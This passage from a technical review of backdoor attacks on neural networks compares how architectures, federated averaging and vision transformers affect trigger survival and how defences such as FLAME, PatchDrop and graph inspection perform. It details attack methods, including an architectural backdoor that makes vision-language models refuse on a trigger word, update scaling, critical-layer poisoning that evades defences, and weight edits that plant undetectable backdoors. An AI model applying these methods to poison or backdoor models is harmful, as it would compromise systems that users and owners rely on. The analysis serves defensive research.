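Later attacks add routes to larger models. The attack in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) passes information between different users' requests when a server processes them together. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, target models that answer questions about images. These models have a residual stream, the running total that skip connections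 carry from block to block. When a fixed detector finds a trigger word in the input, the model adds a fixed vector to this stream at one layer.

To make two models refuse harmless questions, Briglia and colleagues calculated the vector from the average difference between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. The attack succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of questions. The detector reads the input directly, so the trigger's signal doesn't have to pass through the early layers, and the later layers receive a signal in a direction they already use for refusals. The attack's success therefore doesn't imply that the residual stream would carry an arbitrary trigger's signal equally well.

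### Searching for exploitable designs

An attacker can also search ordinary architectures for a vulnerable one, without adding a detector. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes EVAS, a program that does this by searching 15,625 possible cells built from convolutions, average pooling, skip connections and empty links. EVAS was developed by the group that had found that networks produced by ordinary architecture search were easier to backdoor than hand-designed ones.

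The attack uses a second network, the generator, to produce a different trigger for each image. EVAS gives each cell random weights and estimates how easily a generator could learn to fool it. The estimate uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a network's outputs change during training. A small ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest indicates fast learning. Across 900 random cells, a smaller ratio correlated with a higher ASR, so EVAS can rank cells without training them.

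The victim trains the chosen architecture on clean data, and the attacker then trains a generator against the resulting network. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. For the last column, Pang, Li and colleagues reset the network's weights and retrained it on clean data, but kept the old generator.

| Architecture | Accuracy | ASR | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by EVAS | 94.26% | 81.51% | 64.57% |
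| ResNet-18 | 96.10% | 59.73% | 31.15% |
| First random cell | 91.91% | 53.21% | 39.72% |
| Second random cell | 92.05% | 47.04% | 45.02% |

The ResNet-18 had no planted backdoor, yet the generated triggers worked on about 60% of images. Much of the attack success rate therefore seems to reflect the ordinary vulnerability of clean networks to adversarial examples. The search added about 22 points to that baseline. Retraining weakened the attack on every architecture but didn't eliminate it. On CIFAR-100, the EVAS design's attack success rate after retraining was 49.47%, only about five points above ResNet-18's 44.39%.

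Pang, Li and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of convolutions create "shortcuts" that recognise triggers. They tested 32 variants of the EVAS cell with different combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions. ASR ranged from 48.46% to 87.05%, while accuracy stayed between 91.66% and 94.67%. Changing one convolution in the best variant from 3×3 to 1×1 reduced ASR to 53.97%. The skip connection can't account for these differences because it was the same in all the variants.

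Some of the variation may be due to chance. The best variant seems to be the original EVAS design, since both have 94.26% accuracy, but its ASR is 87.05% here and 81.51% in the main experiment.

### Inspecting the model's graph

An architectural backdoor can survive a complete change of weights, so a defender has to inspect the computational graph, which records the model's operations and how they connect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. Langford and colleagues narrow the search further by noting that a fixed detector needs data the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights, such as the raw image or the final class scores, so the defender can trace where that data goes.

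By this criterion, the skip connections inside a ResNet are poor places for a fixed detector. They start after a trained convolution layer, and the attacker can't know in advance what the trigger will look like there. In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) likewise call skip connections "perfectly benign" in themselves and see a risk only when an attacker uses the extra routing to hide malicious logic.

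The survey describes several ways to look for such logic. Comparing the exported graph with the intended architecture takes little effort and can reveal an extra branch, but it may miss a backdoor spread over many layers. The defender also has to check the compiled model, because a compromised compiler can insert a branch that never appears in the source code. Testing many inputs can confirm that a suspicious branch is harmful, but is unlikely to find a trigger that requires several conditions at once. Formal verification can prove that no small change to a given input activates the branch, but current tools don't work well on models with more than about ten million parameters.

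Reading the code isn't reliable either. Langford and colleagues asked 11 students and researchers from one computer science department to examine model definitions for two minutes each. According to the counts for each architecture, they found the backdoor in 11 of 30 cases and suspected harmless code in 17. The sample is too small for a precise detection rate. In tests from January 2024, Bard generally outperformed the participants and GPT-3.5 found almost nothing, but both chatbots are now obsolete.

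Harmless networks can also look suspicious. Langford and colleagues point out that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a common object detector, closely resembles a backdoor. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged possible architectural backdoors in public model repositories, but that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

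## A federated learning study that scores architectures by their response to triggers

In federated learning, an attacker usually controls only a small share of the training. A server keeps a global model and sends copies to clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the resulting weight changes. The server averages these changes, applies the average to the global model and starts the next round. The standard version of this procedure is FedAvg.

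A backdoor in a federated learning system has to survive the averaging, and the trigger's signal then has to cross the network's layers. Wang and colleagues, who state the hypothesis about skip connections most directly, argue that the architecture affects both steps. They propose two scores for how well an architecture suits a trigger.

### How averaging weakens a backdoor

Suppose ten clients take part in a round and one of them is malicious. The trigger detector needs a certain weight to rise by 1, so the malicious client raises it by 1, while the nine honest clients each lower it by 0.05. The average change is (1 − 9 × 0.05)/10 = 0.055, about a twentieth of what the attacker wanted. If the attacker misses the next two rounds and the honest clients each keep lowering the weight by 0.05, it ends up lower than it started.

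*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes how averaging cancels most of the malicious contribution and how the rest soon disappears from the global model. The attacker can compensate by scaling up the malicious update. In the example, multiplying the update by ten gives an average change of 0.955. Scaling works best late in training, when the honest clients' changes tend to cancel out.

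How quickly a model forgets a backdoor depends on which weights hold it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) has the attacker use the previous round's update to identify the weights that honest clients change most, and avoid changing them. It measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds between the attacker leaving and ASR falling below 50%. In a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds, while one that avoided those weights lasted 67.

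An architecture could therefore affect persistence without affecting forward survival if its backdoors tended to be stored in weights that honest clients rarely change. But persistence varies widely even within a single architecture. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), three attackers with different target classes tried to backdoor the same ResNet-18 between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. With two of the six attack methods, ASR was still above 90% at round 3,000. With the other four, including Neurotoxin, it fell quickly.

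### A sensitivity score and a compatibility score

Wang and colleagues compare a fixed trigger with a "fractal" one, whose pattern repeats at several scales. To make it, they blur a self-similar template by different amounts, add the results, and mix the sum into the image's spatial frequencies. They expect this trigger to work especially well in networks with many routes.

For an image x with trigger δ, they define the response of layer l as

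R_l(δ) = ‖∂f_l(x + δ)/∂δ‖

where f_l is the layer's output. The sensitivity score of the whole network is a weighted sum of these responses:

SRS(δ) = α_1 R_1(δ) + α_2 R_2(δ) + … + α_L R_L(δ)

The compatibility score compares the two triggers:

SCC = SRS(fractal) / SRS(fixed)

A score above 1 is supposed to mean that the architecture favours the fractal trigger.

Suppose a three-layer network has responses of 1, 1 and 3 to the fractal trigger and 2, 2 and 2 to the fixed one. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the sensitivity scores are 2.2 and 2.0, so the compatibility score is 1.1. With equal weights, the sensitivity scores are 1.67 and 2.0 and the compatibility score is 0.83, so changing only the weights changes which trigger has the higher sensitivity score.

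Wang and colleagues give higher weights to deeper layers and to layers with residual or dense connections because they expect these layers to influence the prediction more, but they don't list the values. A network with skip connections therefore gets a higher sensitivity score partly by definition, so the score can't be independent evidence that skip connections preserve triggers. The compatibility score avoids this problem only if the extra weight is the same in every layer, because the weight then cancels out of the ratio.

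Another problem is that R_l, the size of the layer's Jacobian at the triggered image, measures how the output would respond to a further small change in the input, not how much the trigger has already changed the output. In a purely linear network, the Jacobian is the same for every image, so the compatibility score would be exactly 1 for any two triggers, even if the first layer erased one and passed on the other.

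*Unveiling Hidden Threats* (Wang, Shen and Lam, 2025), an earlier paper on fractal triggers, used a better measure. It defined a trigger's strength as the average distance between the network's features with and without the trigger, which would distinguish the two triggers in the linear example. However, it tested only ResNet-18, so it didn't compare architectures.

### The score they actually estimate

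In practice, Wang and colleagues use a small set of probe images to measure the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, instead of computing the layer responses. The estimated sensitivity is the average size of this gradient on triggered images minus its average size on clean ones. The estimated compatibility is that difference for the fractal trigger divided by the difference for the fixed trigger.

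The compatibility score is unstable because it divides by a difference that can be close to zero. If the gradient has size 2.0 on clean images, 2.6 with the fractal trigger and 2.3 with the fixed one, the score is 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the fixed trigger gives 2.03 instead, the score rises to 20. If the fixed trigger gives 1.9, the score is −6.

The estimate uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which shows how strongly training on an image would change the network. This is closer to how readily the network learns a trigger than to whether the trigger's signal passes through its layers. Wang and colleagues don't check whether the estimate agrees with the score they defined.

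Their account of averaging has a similar gap, because they assume that a malicious client's effect on the global model grows with its weight in the average and with both scores. But a signal can cross the layers of a client's network easily even if other clients quickly overwrite the weights that detect it, as the *Neurotoxin* results suggest. The study needs to demonstrate the link between forward survival and persistence rather than build it into the formula.

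### Comparing the architectures

The experiments simulate 100 clients with uneven mixes of classes. In each round, ten clients are chosen at random and FedAvg combines their updates. One set of experiments uses half of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 25,000 images or about 250 per client. The other uses ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 130,000 training images.

Wang and colleagues used five main architectures: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, and DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ViT-Base on both datasets. All clients in a federation train the same architecture, since FedAvg can't average the weights of a ResNet with those of a VGG.

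With a "poisoning ratio" of 10% on CIFAR-10, the fractal attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.0% on ViT-Base, well below its ASR on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Its ASR on VGG-16 was also lower than on those two. To reach an ASR of 85%, the attacker needed a ratio of 5% on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but about 12% on ViT-Base. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-100. Across architectures on CIFAR-10, the compatibility score and ASR had a correlation of 0.91.

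The study also tested differential privacy, a defence that adds random noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one client's data. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell steadily as the noise increased.

| Noise level | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.2% |
| 0.05 | 70.1% |
| 0.10 | 58.7% |
| 0.20 | 37.8% |

The results don't include BA at these noise levels, so the noise may have damaged the whole model and not just the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues did check this in their own test. Noise too weak to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs still shortened the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor from 17 rounds to 13 and of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 to 41. In both studies, the noise interferes with the weights that hold the backdoor, so a fall in ASR doesn't show that the trigger's signal crosses the layers less easily.

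### Can the architecture explain the differences?

The gap between 5% and 12% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't define the poisoning ratio. It could be the share of malicious clients or the share of training images that carry the trigger. If five out of 100 clients are malicious and half of each one's images carry the trigger, the first share is 5% and the second is about 2.5%. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* avoids this ambiguity by reporting both the share of malicious clients and the number of poisoned images.

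The attack also multiplies the trigger's strength by the network's compatibility score raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a network that scores 1.5 gets a trigger about 37% stronger than one that scores 0.8. Another rule weakens the trigger for networks with a high sensitivity score, so the combined effect could be a stronger or weaker trigger. The comparison therefore doesn't hold the trigger constant, and the compatibility score helps set the strength of the attack whose success it is supposed to predict.

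The correlation of 0.91 seems to rest on five architectures at most, the four in the CIFAR-10 design and a "shallow CNN" that appears only in the discussion of this result. With five independent points, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.99, and with four it includes zero. More points from the same few networks, such as results at another poisoning ratio, wouldn't add much independent evidence about architecture.

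The networks also differ in more than their connections. ViT-Base is much larger than ResNet-18 and processes images differently. Transformers of its size usually need pretraining on a large dataset to do well on 25,000 images. Wang and colleagues report high BA for ViT-Base but don't mention pretraining, which could also affect how easily the network learns a trigger.

ViT-Base fits the hypothesis poorly. It had the weakest backdoor, even though it has three times as many skip connections as ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues can attribute this to dispersed representations, but they don't measure dispersion in any of the networks. The hypothesis therefore relies on one explanation for VGG-16 and another for ViT-Base, and no experiment tests them separately. Zhu and colleagues also found high attack success rates on three vision transformers, so such models don't resist backdoors in general.

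On ResNet-18 at a 5% ratio, choosing the malicious clients by their compatibility scores gave an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 68.3% without this selection, the largest effect of any component of the attack. This appears to support the scores more directly, but every client in the test had the same architecture, so the scores could differ only because the clients had different data or had reached different points in training, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The result suggests that some clients are more useful to an attacker than others, and it shows that the score isn't a fixed property of an architecture.

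The paper's conclusion describes a different attack, FDBA, which builds triggers from the edges in an image, and reports an ASR of 94.5% on CIFAR-10, but none of the paper's experiments test it. The same lead researcher had published an edge-based attack in *Advancing Evasion* (Wang, Shen and Ke, 2025), so the text may have come from related work by mistake. The error suggests that nobody checked the paper carefully, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Wang and colleagues also report no repeated runs for the comparison between architectures.

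The study advises defenders to reduce the number of routes through a network and its reuse of features, but it doesn't test this advice. A direct test would compare two federations that use the same trigger strength and differ only in whether their ResNets have skip connections. Measuring the attack success rate in the malicious client's model before averaging, in the global model just after averaging, and in the global model some rounds later would show whether the two architectures differ in learning the trigger or in retaining it.

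### Other federated studies find little difference

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, who located backdoor-critical layers by swapping layers between clean and backdoored networks, also compared VGG19 with ResNet-18 in a similar federation. It had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten clients per round. Half of each malicious client's data carried a fixed 5×5 patch. In a second attack, the malicious clients split the patch into four smaller pieces. The table shows ASR under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, from five repeated experiments.

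| Clients' data | Trigger | VGG19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Whole patch | 73.13% | 70.20% |
| Similar | Split patch | 40.67% | 16.93% |
| Uneven | Whole patch | 74.69% | 70.53% |
| Uneven | Split patch | 25.88% | 10.94% |

VGG19, the plain network, had the higher ASR in all four cases. The gap was only three or four points with the whole patch, but with the split patch, VGG19's ASR was more than twice ResNet-18's. BA differed by less than four points in each case, so a failure to learn the main task doesn't explain the gap. This comparison also varies more than skip connections, and it doesn't include a fractal trigger. Still, the result is the opposite of what we'd expect if a trigger's signal tended to fade in plain networks.

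*Infighting in the Dark* tested its own attack on five architectures. ASR was 98.80% on ResNet-18, 99.63% on ResNet-34, 99.21% on VGG11, 99.82% on VGG19 and 97.65% on MobileNet-V2. The paper concludes that the attack is "not sensitive to specific model structures". However, the attack optimises its trigger against the current global model, which may compensate for differences between architectures. As with *SPA*, which used the same five architectures, every ASR is so close to 100% that the test could miss a difference that a weaker attack would reveal.

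### Which layers carry the backdoor through averaging

An attacker can backdoor a network by poisoning only some of its layers. In the attack that Zhuang and colleagues designed, the malicious client runs the layer-swapping test on its own data and ranks the layers by how far ASR falls when it replaces each one with its clean version. It then inserts backdoored layers into a clean model in that order until ASR reaches 95% of the fully backdoored model's level, and it treats the inserted layers as the backdoor-critical ones.

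A client that uploads a model backdoored only in the critical layers changes fewer weights and looks more like an honest participant. When clients had similar data, an ordinary BadNets attack on ResNet-18 had an average attack success rate of 3.33% against FLAME, a defence that rejects unusual updates. The attack on critical layers reached 89.41%.

The number of critical layers depends heavily on the trigger. In ResNet-18, fixed patterns needed about 9% of the layers, usually including the last layer. A photo-filter trigger needed 7%, all of them convolution layers. Triggers produced by a generator network needed 41%. The same architecture can hold either a concentrated or a dispersed backdoor, at least by layer count. A lower learning rate and more epochs also tended to increase the number of critical layers.

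This makes it hard to call a whole architecture "dispersed", as the hypothesis does. Zhuang and colleagues also found that critical layers tend to lie near the output in image classifiers, but the exact set varies by network. In BERT, a transformer for text, the critical layers include parts of the attention mechanism but not the final classification layer.

However, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* that critical layers depend on the layers before them, so moving backdoored ones into a clean model can disrupt both the backdoor and ordinary classification. They freeze the clean layers and fine-tune the inserted ones on poisoned data. Their attack reached an ASR of 96.98% on ResNet-18 under FLAME and 96% on VGG-19 under plain FedAvg, so both kinds of network can hold such a backdoor. A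 swapping test without fine-tuning can therefore miss layers that would support the backdoor after it.

Defenders can use the same idea. *FedSurrogate* (2026) looks for the five layers where clients' updates differ most. When it identifies a malicious client, it replaces only those layers with the corresponding layers from a similar, trusted client.

Attackers still have to take part often enough. Zhuang and colleagues found that their attack on ResNet-18 worked with two malicious clients among 100, which gave the attacker one update every five rounds. It failed with only one, which took part every ten rounds. They suggest that averaging neutralised the backdoor between the attacker's updates.

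One control experiment hints at a difference between plain and residual networks. Under FLAME, malicious clients poisoned the same number of layers, chosen at random from outside the critical set. ASR was 3.36% on VGG19 but 46.48% on ResNet-18. The server accepted 98.5% of the malicious updates in both cases, so the defence's filtering can't explain the gap. Evidently, ResNet-18 layers that the swapping test hadn't marked as critical could still carry much of the backdoor.

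Skip connections are a possible reason, because they let a signal from one block bypass the branches of later blocks. But the two networks also differ in the number and type of their layers, and a random choice of layers may include more useful ones in one network than in the other. Repeating this control on a ResNet with and without its skip connections would show whether they let a backdoor take hold in more layers.

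## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

In the federated study by Wang and colleagues, ViT-Base had the weakest backdoor, and the only explanation they can offer is that its representations are dispersed. This is plausible because attention mixes information from all parts of an image, which might dilute the signal from a local trigger patch. If so, vision transformers should also resist small patches better than convolutional networks do in ordinary, non-federated training.

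### One tile among 196

A 16-pixel square in the top left corner of a 224 by 224 picture fills exactly one of the 196 tiles that a vision transformer turns into tokens. If the square is moved eight pixels right and eight down, it covers a quarter of each of four tiles.

The class token collects information from the tiles through attention. Each token i gets a score s_i, and its weight in the total is

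a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over all 197 tokens (196 tiles and the class token itself). If all the scores are equal, every token has a weight of 1/197, or about 0.5%. A patch that changes its tile's information by 1 unit then changes what the class token receives by only 0.005. But the weight rises steeply if the patch's tile scores higher than the rest.

| Lead of the patch's tile in score | Its weight |
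|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 8 | 94% |

Attention can average a trigger patch away or let it dominate, depending on the learned weights. During training on poisoned data, raising the attention score of the tile containing the patch reduces the network's loss.

An overlay on the whole picture doesn't need a high attention score. If it shifts every tile's information by 0.05 in the same direction, attention spread equally across the tiles passes on nearly the full 0.05, ten times what it passes on from the patch. If attention mostly averages, transformers should therefore be more resistant to patches than to overlays.

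Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, found the reverse. They fine-tuned two ResNets and two sizes of DeiT (a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet) for one epoch, with 10% of the images poisoned. The patch was a white square, and the overlay was a Hello Kitty picture mixed in at a ratio α of 0.02 or 0.04 during training and 0.2 during testing. The table shows ASR in percent.

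| Network | Square filling one tile | Same square across four tiles | Overlay, α = 0.02 | Overlay, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.53 | 92.43 | 94.83 | 99.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08 | 94.58 | 94.73 | 99.89 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 96.29 | 91.07 | 21.21 | 91.48 |
| DeiT-Small | 96.30 | 94.04 | 21.64 | 94.81 |

The square that filled one tile worked better on the transformers than on the ResNets. Shifting it to overlap four tiles lowered the attack success rate by two to five points on the transformers and made almost no difference on the ResNets. This fits the attention maps, where attention to the covered area rose clearly only when the square filled a tile. Still, the shifted square worked more than 90% of the time, so a trigger doesn't need to stand out on an attention map to reach the output.

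The faintest training overlay failed on both transformers, probably because they hadn't learned it. The test overlay had the same strength in every case, and the transformers trained at α = 0.04 responded to it on over 91% of images, so a DeiT can evidently carry this overlay to its output once trained to do so. The single epoch of fine-tuning also changed the ResNets much more than the transformers. At α = 0.02, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 69.10% to 58.68%, while both transformers lost less than a point.

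Yuan and colleagues optimised the pixels of a one-tile trigger to attract as much attention as possible in every layer. After one epoch of training on poisoned data, the attack success rate was 100% on all six transformers they tested. The same trigger worked on at most 0.02% of images in clean networks, so the poisoned training had created the link between the trigger and the target class.

### Patches passing through frozen layers

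In those experiments, the whole network could adapt to the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) instead froze networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer, with 600 poisoned images making up 0.05% of the data. This setup suits the question of whether a trigger's effect survives to the last layer, because the attack can succeed only if earlier layers that never adapted to the trigger pass on enough of the patch's effect.

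The trigger was a 30-pixel square, which touches four to nine tiles depending on its position. The two attacks tested were BadNets and a hidden-trigger attack. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the trigger. Each one looks like the target class, but the attacker has adjusted its pixels so that the network represents it like a triggered image of another class. On ViT-Base, the attack success rate was 69.6% with BadNets and 61.4% with the hidden trigger.

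Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues added WaNet and more architectures in a second paper, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The figures are ASR in percent, averaged over ten pairs of source and target classes.

| Network | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 63.00 | 55.00 | 12.80 | 43.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.20 | 41.80 | 26.00 | 41.33 |
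| ResNet-50 | 52.40 | 34.80 | 32.22 | 39.80 |
| ViT-Base | 69.60 | 61.40 | 41.80 | 57.60 |
| CaiT | 68.67 | 81.60 | 29.30 | 59.85 |
| PatchConv | 46.20 | 38.40 | 35.40 | 40.00 |
| ResMLP | 27.00 | 23.20 | 27.80 | 26.00 |

CaiT is a transformer with extra attention layers at the end for the class token. PatchConv is a convolutional network that uses attention only to combine its final features. Like CaiT, ResMLP cuts the image into tiles, but it mixes them with weights that stay the same for every image.

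Neither paper supports the claim that vision transformers suppress triggers. The second calls ViT the least robust architecture, although CaiT's average attack success rate is slightly higher. It hypothesizes that self-attention and the transformer blocks preserve low-level features deep into the network.

With the hidden trigger, ASR varied widely by class pair, from 32% to 84% on ViT-Base and from 6% to 60% on ResNet-50. Both networks were tested on the same ten pairs, and ViT-Base had the higher ASR on nine and tied on the tenth, so the choice of classes doesn't explain the gap between them.

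ResMLP's results count against both halves of the original hypothesis. It had the lowest average ASR even though it has skip connections throughout, and its ASR was far from ViT's even though both models mix information across the whole image. The important difference may be that attention can give a patch more weight when it contains something striking, while ResMLP's fixed mixing weights can't respond to what a patch contains.

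Subramanya and colleagues tested the effect of self-attention by replacing the self-attention layers of a ViT-Small with ResMLP's mixing layers. They kept the class token and normalisation, trained the network from scratch on ImageNet, and then froze it. The attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 54.4% with BadNets, from 56.2% to 37.4% with the hidden trigger, and from 27.4% to 20.4% with WaNet.

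This is the most controlled comparison of architectures here, because it changes one component and keeps the skip connections. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 78.19% to 72.65%, so the altered network may have weaker features. Weaker features can't fully explain differences in ASR, though, since ResNet-18 was even less accurate, at 66.73%, and had a BadNets ASR of 56.2%.

### Finding the patch and covering it

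An interpretation map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a network's answer. The 2022 paper used such maps on images with the hidden trigger and placed a black square of the trigger's size over the most important spot. It measured how well the square matched the trigger by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Network | Match | ASR before covering | ASR after covering |
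|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% |

The maps usually located the trigger for the networks with attention but not for the others. On ViT-Base, covering the spot also raised the share of triggered images assigned to their true class from 21.4% to 66%. On clean images, covering a spot in this way lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for ViT-Base and about ten for ResNet-50.

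This fits the idea that attention concentrates on the patch. It doesn't show that the patch's signal fades in a ResNet, because the maps also missed the trigger on images where the attack succeeded. On those images, the signal reached the output even though it didn't appear on the maps.

The maps for the two kinds of network come from different algorithms, which could account for part of the gap. Subramanya and colleagues tried three methods on ResNet-18, and ASR after covering was between 42% and 43.2% with all three. They conclude that the architecture is responsible, although a better method for convolutional networks could still change the result.

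Covering helps much less when the trigger has no particular location. In the 2024 paper, it lowered WaNet's ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random spot with a black square lowered it to 39.6%.

### Dropping and shuffling tiles

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) measured how two image perturbations changed attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy. PatchDrop removes random tiles from an image, while PatchShuffle rearranges the tiles without removing any. They tested ViT, DeiT, VGG11, ResNet-18 and BiT, a large ResNet designed for pretraining. All five were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned on data with less than 10% poison.

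When the trigger was a BadNets patch, dropping a few image tiles sharply lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on ViT. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ViT's accuracy on clean images barely changed even with almost half of the image missing. The convolutional networks lost much more accuracy, while their ASR fell less.

Removing the tile that contains a patch removes the patch from any network's input, so these results don't show that the trigger reaches the output more reliably in a convolutional network. In several tests, ASR on the convolutional networks rose as more tiles were removed. Removing tiles can't strengthen the patch, so the networks were probably mistaking the damaged images themselves for the target class. To check this, we'd need to know how often the networks assigned damaged images without a trigger to that class.

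Results differed for whole-image triggers such as ReFool, which adds a faint reflection across the picture. When Doan and colleagues shuffled the tiles, ViT's accuracy on clean images fell steeply but its ASR fell only slightly. ViT apparently recognised the reflection from evidence in separate tiles without needing them in their usual places. In the convolutional networks, the gap between accuracy and ASR was smaller, especially in VGG11. Dropping tiles produced no consistent difference between architectures for whole-image triggers.

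A detector based on these differences disturbs each image repeatedly and counts how often the label changes. If each trial drops 6 of 64 tiles and the trigger patch lies within a single tile, the patch disappears in about 9% of trials, and the chance of losing it at least once in 20 trials is about 86%. The detector treats an image as suspicious if its label changes unusually often under PatchDrop or unusually rarely under PatchShuffle.

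For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 88% to 92% of triggered images on all five networks, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.5% of clean images on ViT to 37% on VGG11. Transformers therefore did better in this test mostly because they classify damaged clean images better, so their advantage is weak evidence about the trigger's route. The advantage also depends on the dataset. The paper reports a false-alarm rate below 3% for transformers, but in its results for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rate was 35% for both ViT and DeiT.

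A defender can also use the detector to clean a poisoned training set. Doan and colleagues trained each network for 50 epochs, removed the images it flagged, and trained again. On CIFAR-10, this left the attack success rate at 10.01% for ViT and 15.77% for ResNet-18. ViT's accuracy hardly changed, but ResNet-18's fell to 92.30% because the detector had discarded more clean images.

### Is VGG harder to backdoor than ResNet?

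If triggers needed skip connections, VGG should have a lower attack success rate (ASR) than ResNet. Doan and colleagues measured the following ASRs, in percent, with BadNets before applying any defence.

| Dataset | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT | DeiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.95 | 97.17 | 97.09 | 97.82 | 98.47 |
| GTSRB | 91.21 | 94.33 | 94.77 | 95.62 | 96.46 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.57 | 96.16 | 96.94 | 95.77 | 98.02 |

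VGG11 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on every dataset, but the gap to ResNet-18 ranged from 0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. With WaNet, all 15 ASRs were above 98%, and VGG11's was less than a point below ResNet-18's.

In the 2024 study by Subramanya and colleagues, the frozen networks showed the opposite order for patches. VGG16's ASR was 7 points higher than ResNet-18's with BadNets and 13 points higher with the hidden trigger, but 13 points lower with WaNet. *BackdoorBench* found a similar split between BadNets and WaNet on VGG19. In the federated comparison by Zhuang and colleagues, VGG19 had a higher ASR than ResNet-18 in all four settings.

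So VGG isn't consistently harder to backdoor. It may be harder to backdoor with subtle warps, but the difference nearly vanished when Doan and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on more poisoned data. This suggests that the warp was harder for VGG to learn, since its signal clearly passed through the layers once VGG had learned it.

Networks trained the same way can still differ in how well they learn. *BackdoorBench* trained every network with basic settings and no extra training tricks. On clean CIFAR-10 data, VGG19 reached 92.09% accuracy, close to the 93.65% of the benchmark's ResNet-18 variant. On clean TinyImageNet data, VGG19 reached only 44.94%, compared with 57.81% for the ResNet-18 variant. A network that has more trouble learning the ordinary classes may also have more trouble learning a subtle trigger.

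The benchmark contains 11,492 pairings of attacks with defences, but its direct comparison of architectures covers only three networks and leaves out ViT. According to the benchmark, ASR often varies a lot between repeats when the attacker picks the images to poison at random, so a gap of a few points in a single run means little. DenseNet doesn't appear in any of these comparisons. In the federated study by Wang and colleagues, DenseNet-121 had a higher ASR than VGG-16, but the attack adjusted the trigger's strength to each network.

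### A backdoor without poisoned training data

A lower attack success rate (ASR) after poisoning can mean that a network didn't learn the trigger or that its layers didn't carry the signal to the output. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid the learning step by writing the backdoor directly into a trained classifier. They alter only the fully connected layers after the encoder, which turns the image into a list of d features.

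1. The attacker picks about √d of the features at random and optimises a trigger that raises them while disturbing the others as little as possible. The trigger can change each pixel by up to 24 of 255 brightness levels.
2. In each hidden layer, the attacker adds random multiples of this feature pattern to the incoming weights of a few neurons. The neurons with positive multiples respond more strongly to the trigger, and together they form the pattern for the next layer.
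3. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest multiple to the target class.

The attacker also adds random noise to the altered weights. If finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is as hard as is commonly assumed, no efficient test can reliably tell the altered classifier from a clean one with the same kind of noise.

The fully connected layers have no skip connections between them. Choudhary and colleagues prove that the signal can still pass from one layer to the next if enough of the chosen neurons are already active on clean images, because an active neuron passes the added signal through the ReLU unchanged. The attacker sets the gain directly instead of relying on training with poisoned data to produce it.

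The experiments used a custom convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and ViT-Small. Each cell in the table below gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over ten random seeds, followed by the ASR of the same trigger on the clean network, both in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 / 0.3 | 93.5 / 1.8 | 99.6 / 18.6 |
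| SVHN | 75.5 / 28.6 | 80.4 / 0.9 | 95.5 / 0.4 |
| GTSRB | 75.0 / 11.6 | 60.8 / 2.8 | 70.8 / 1.2 |

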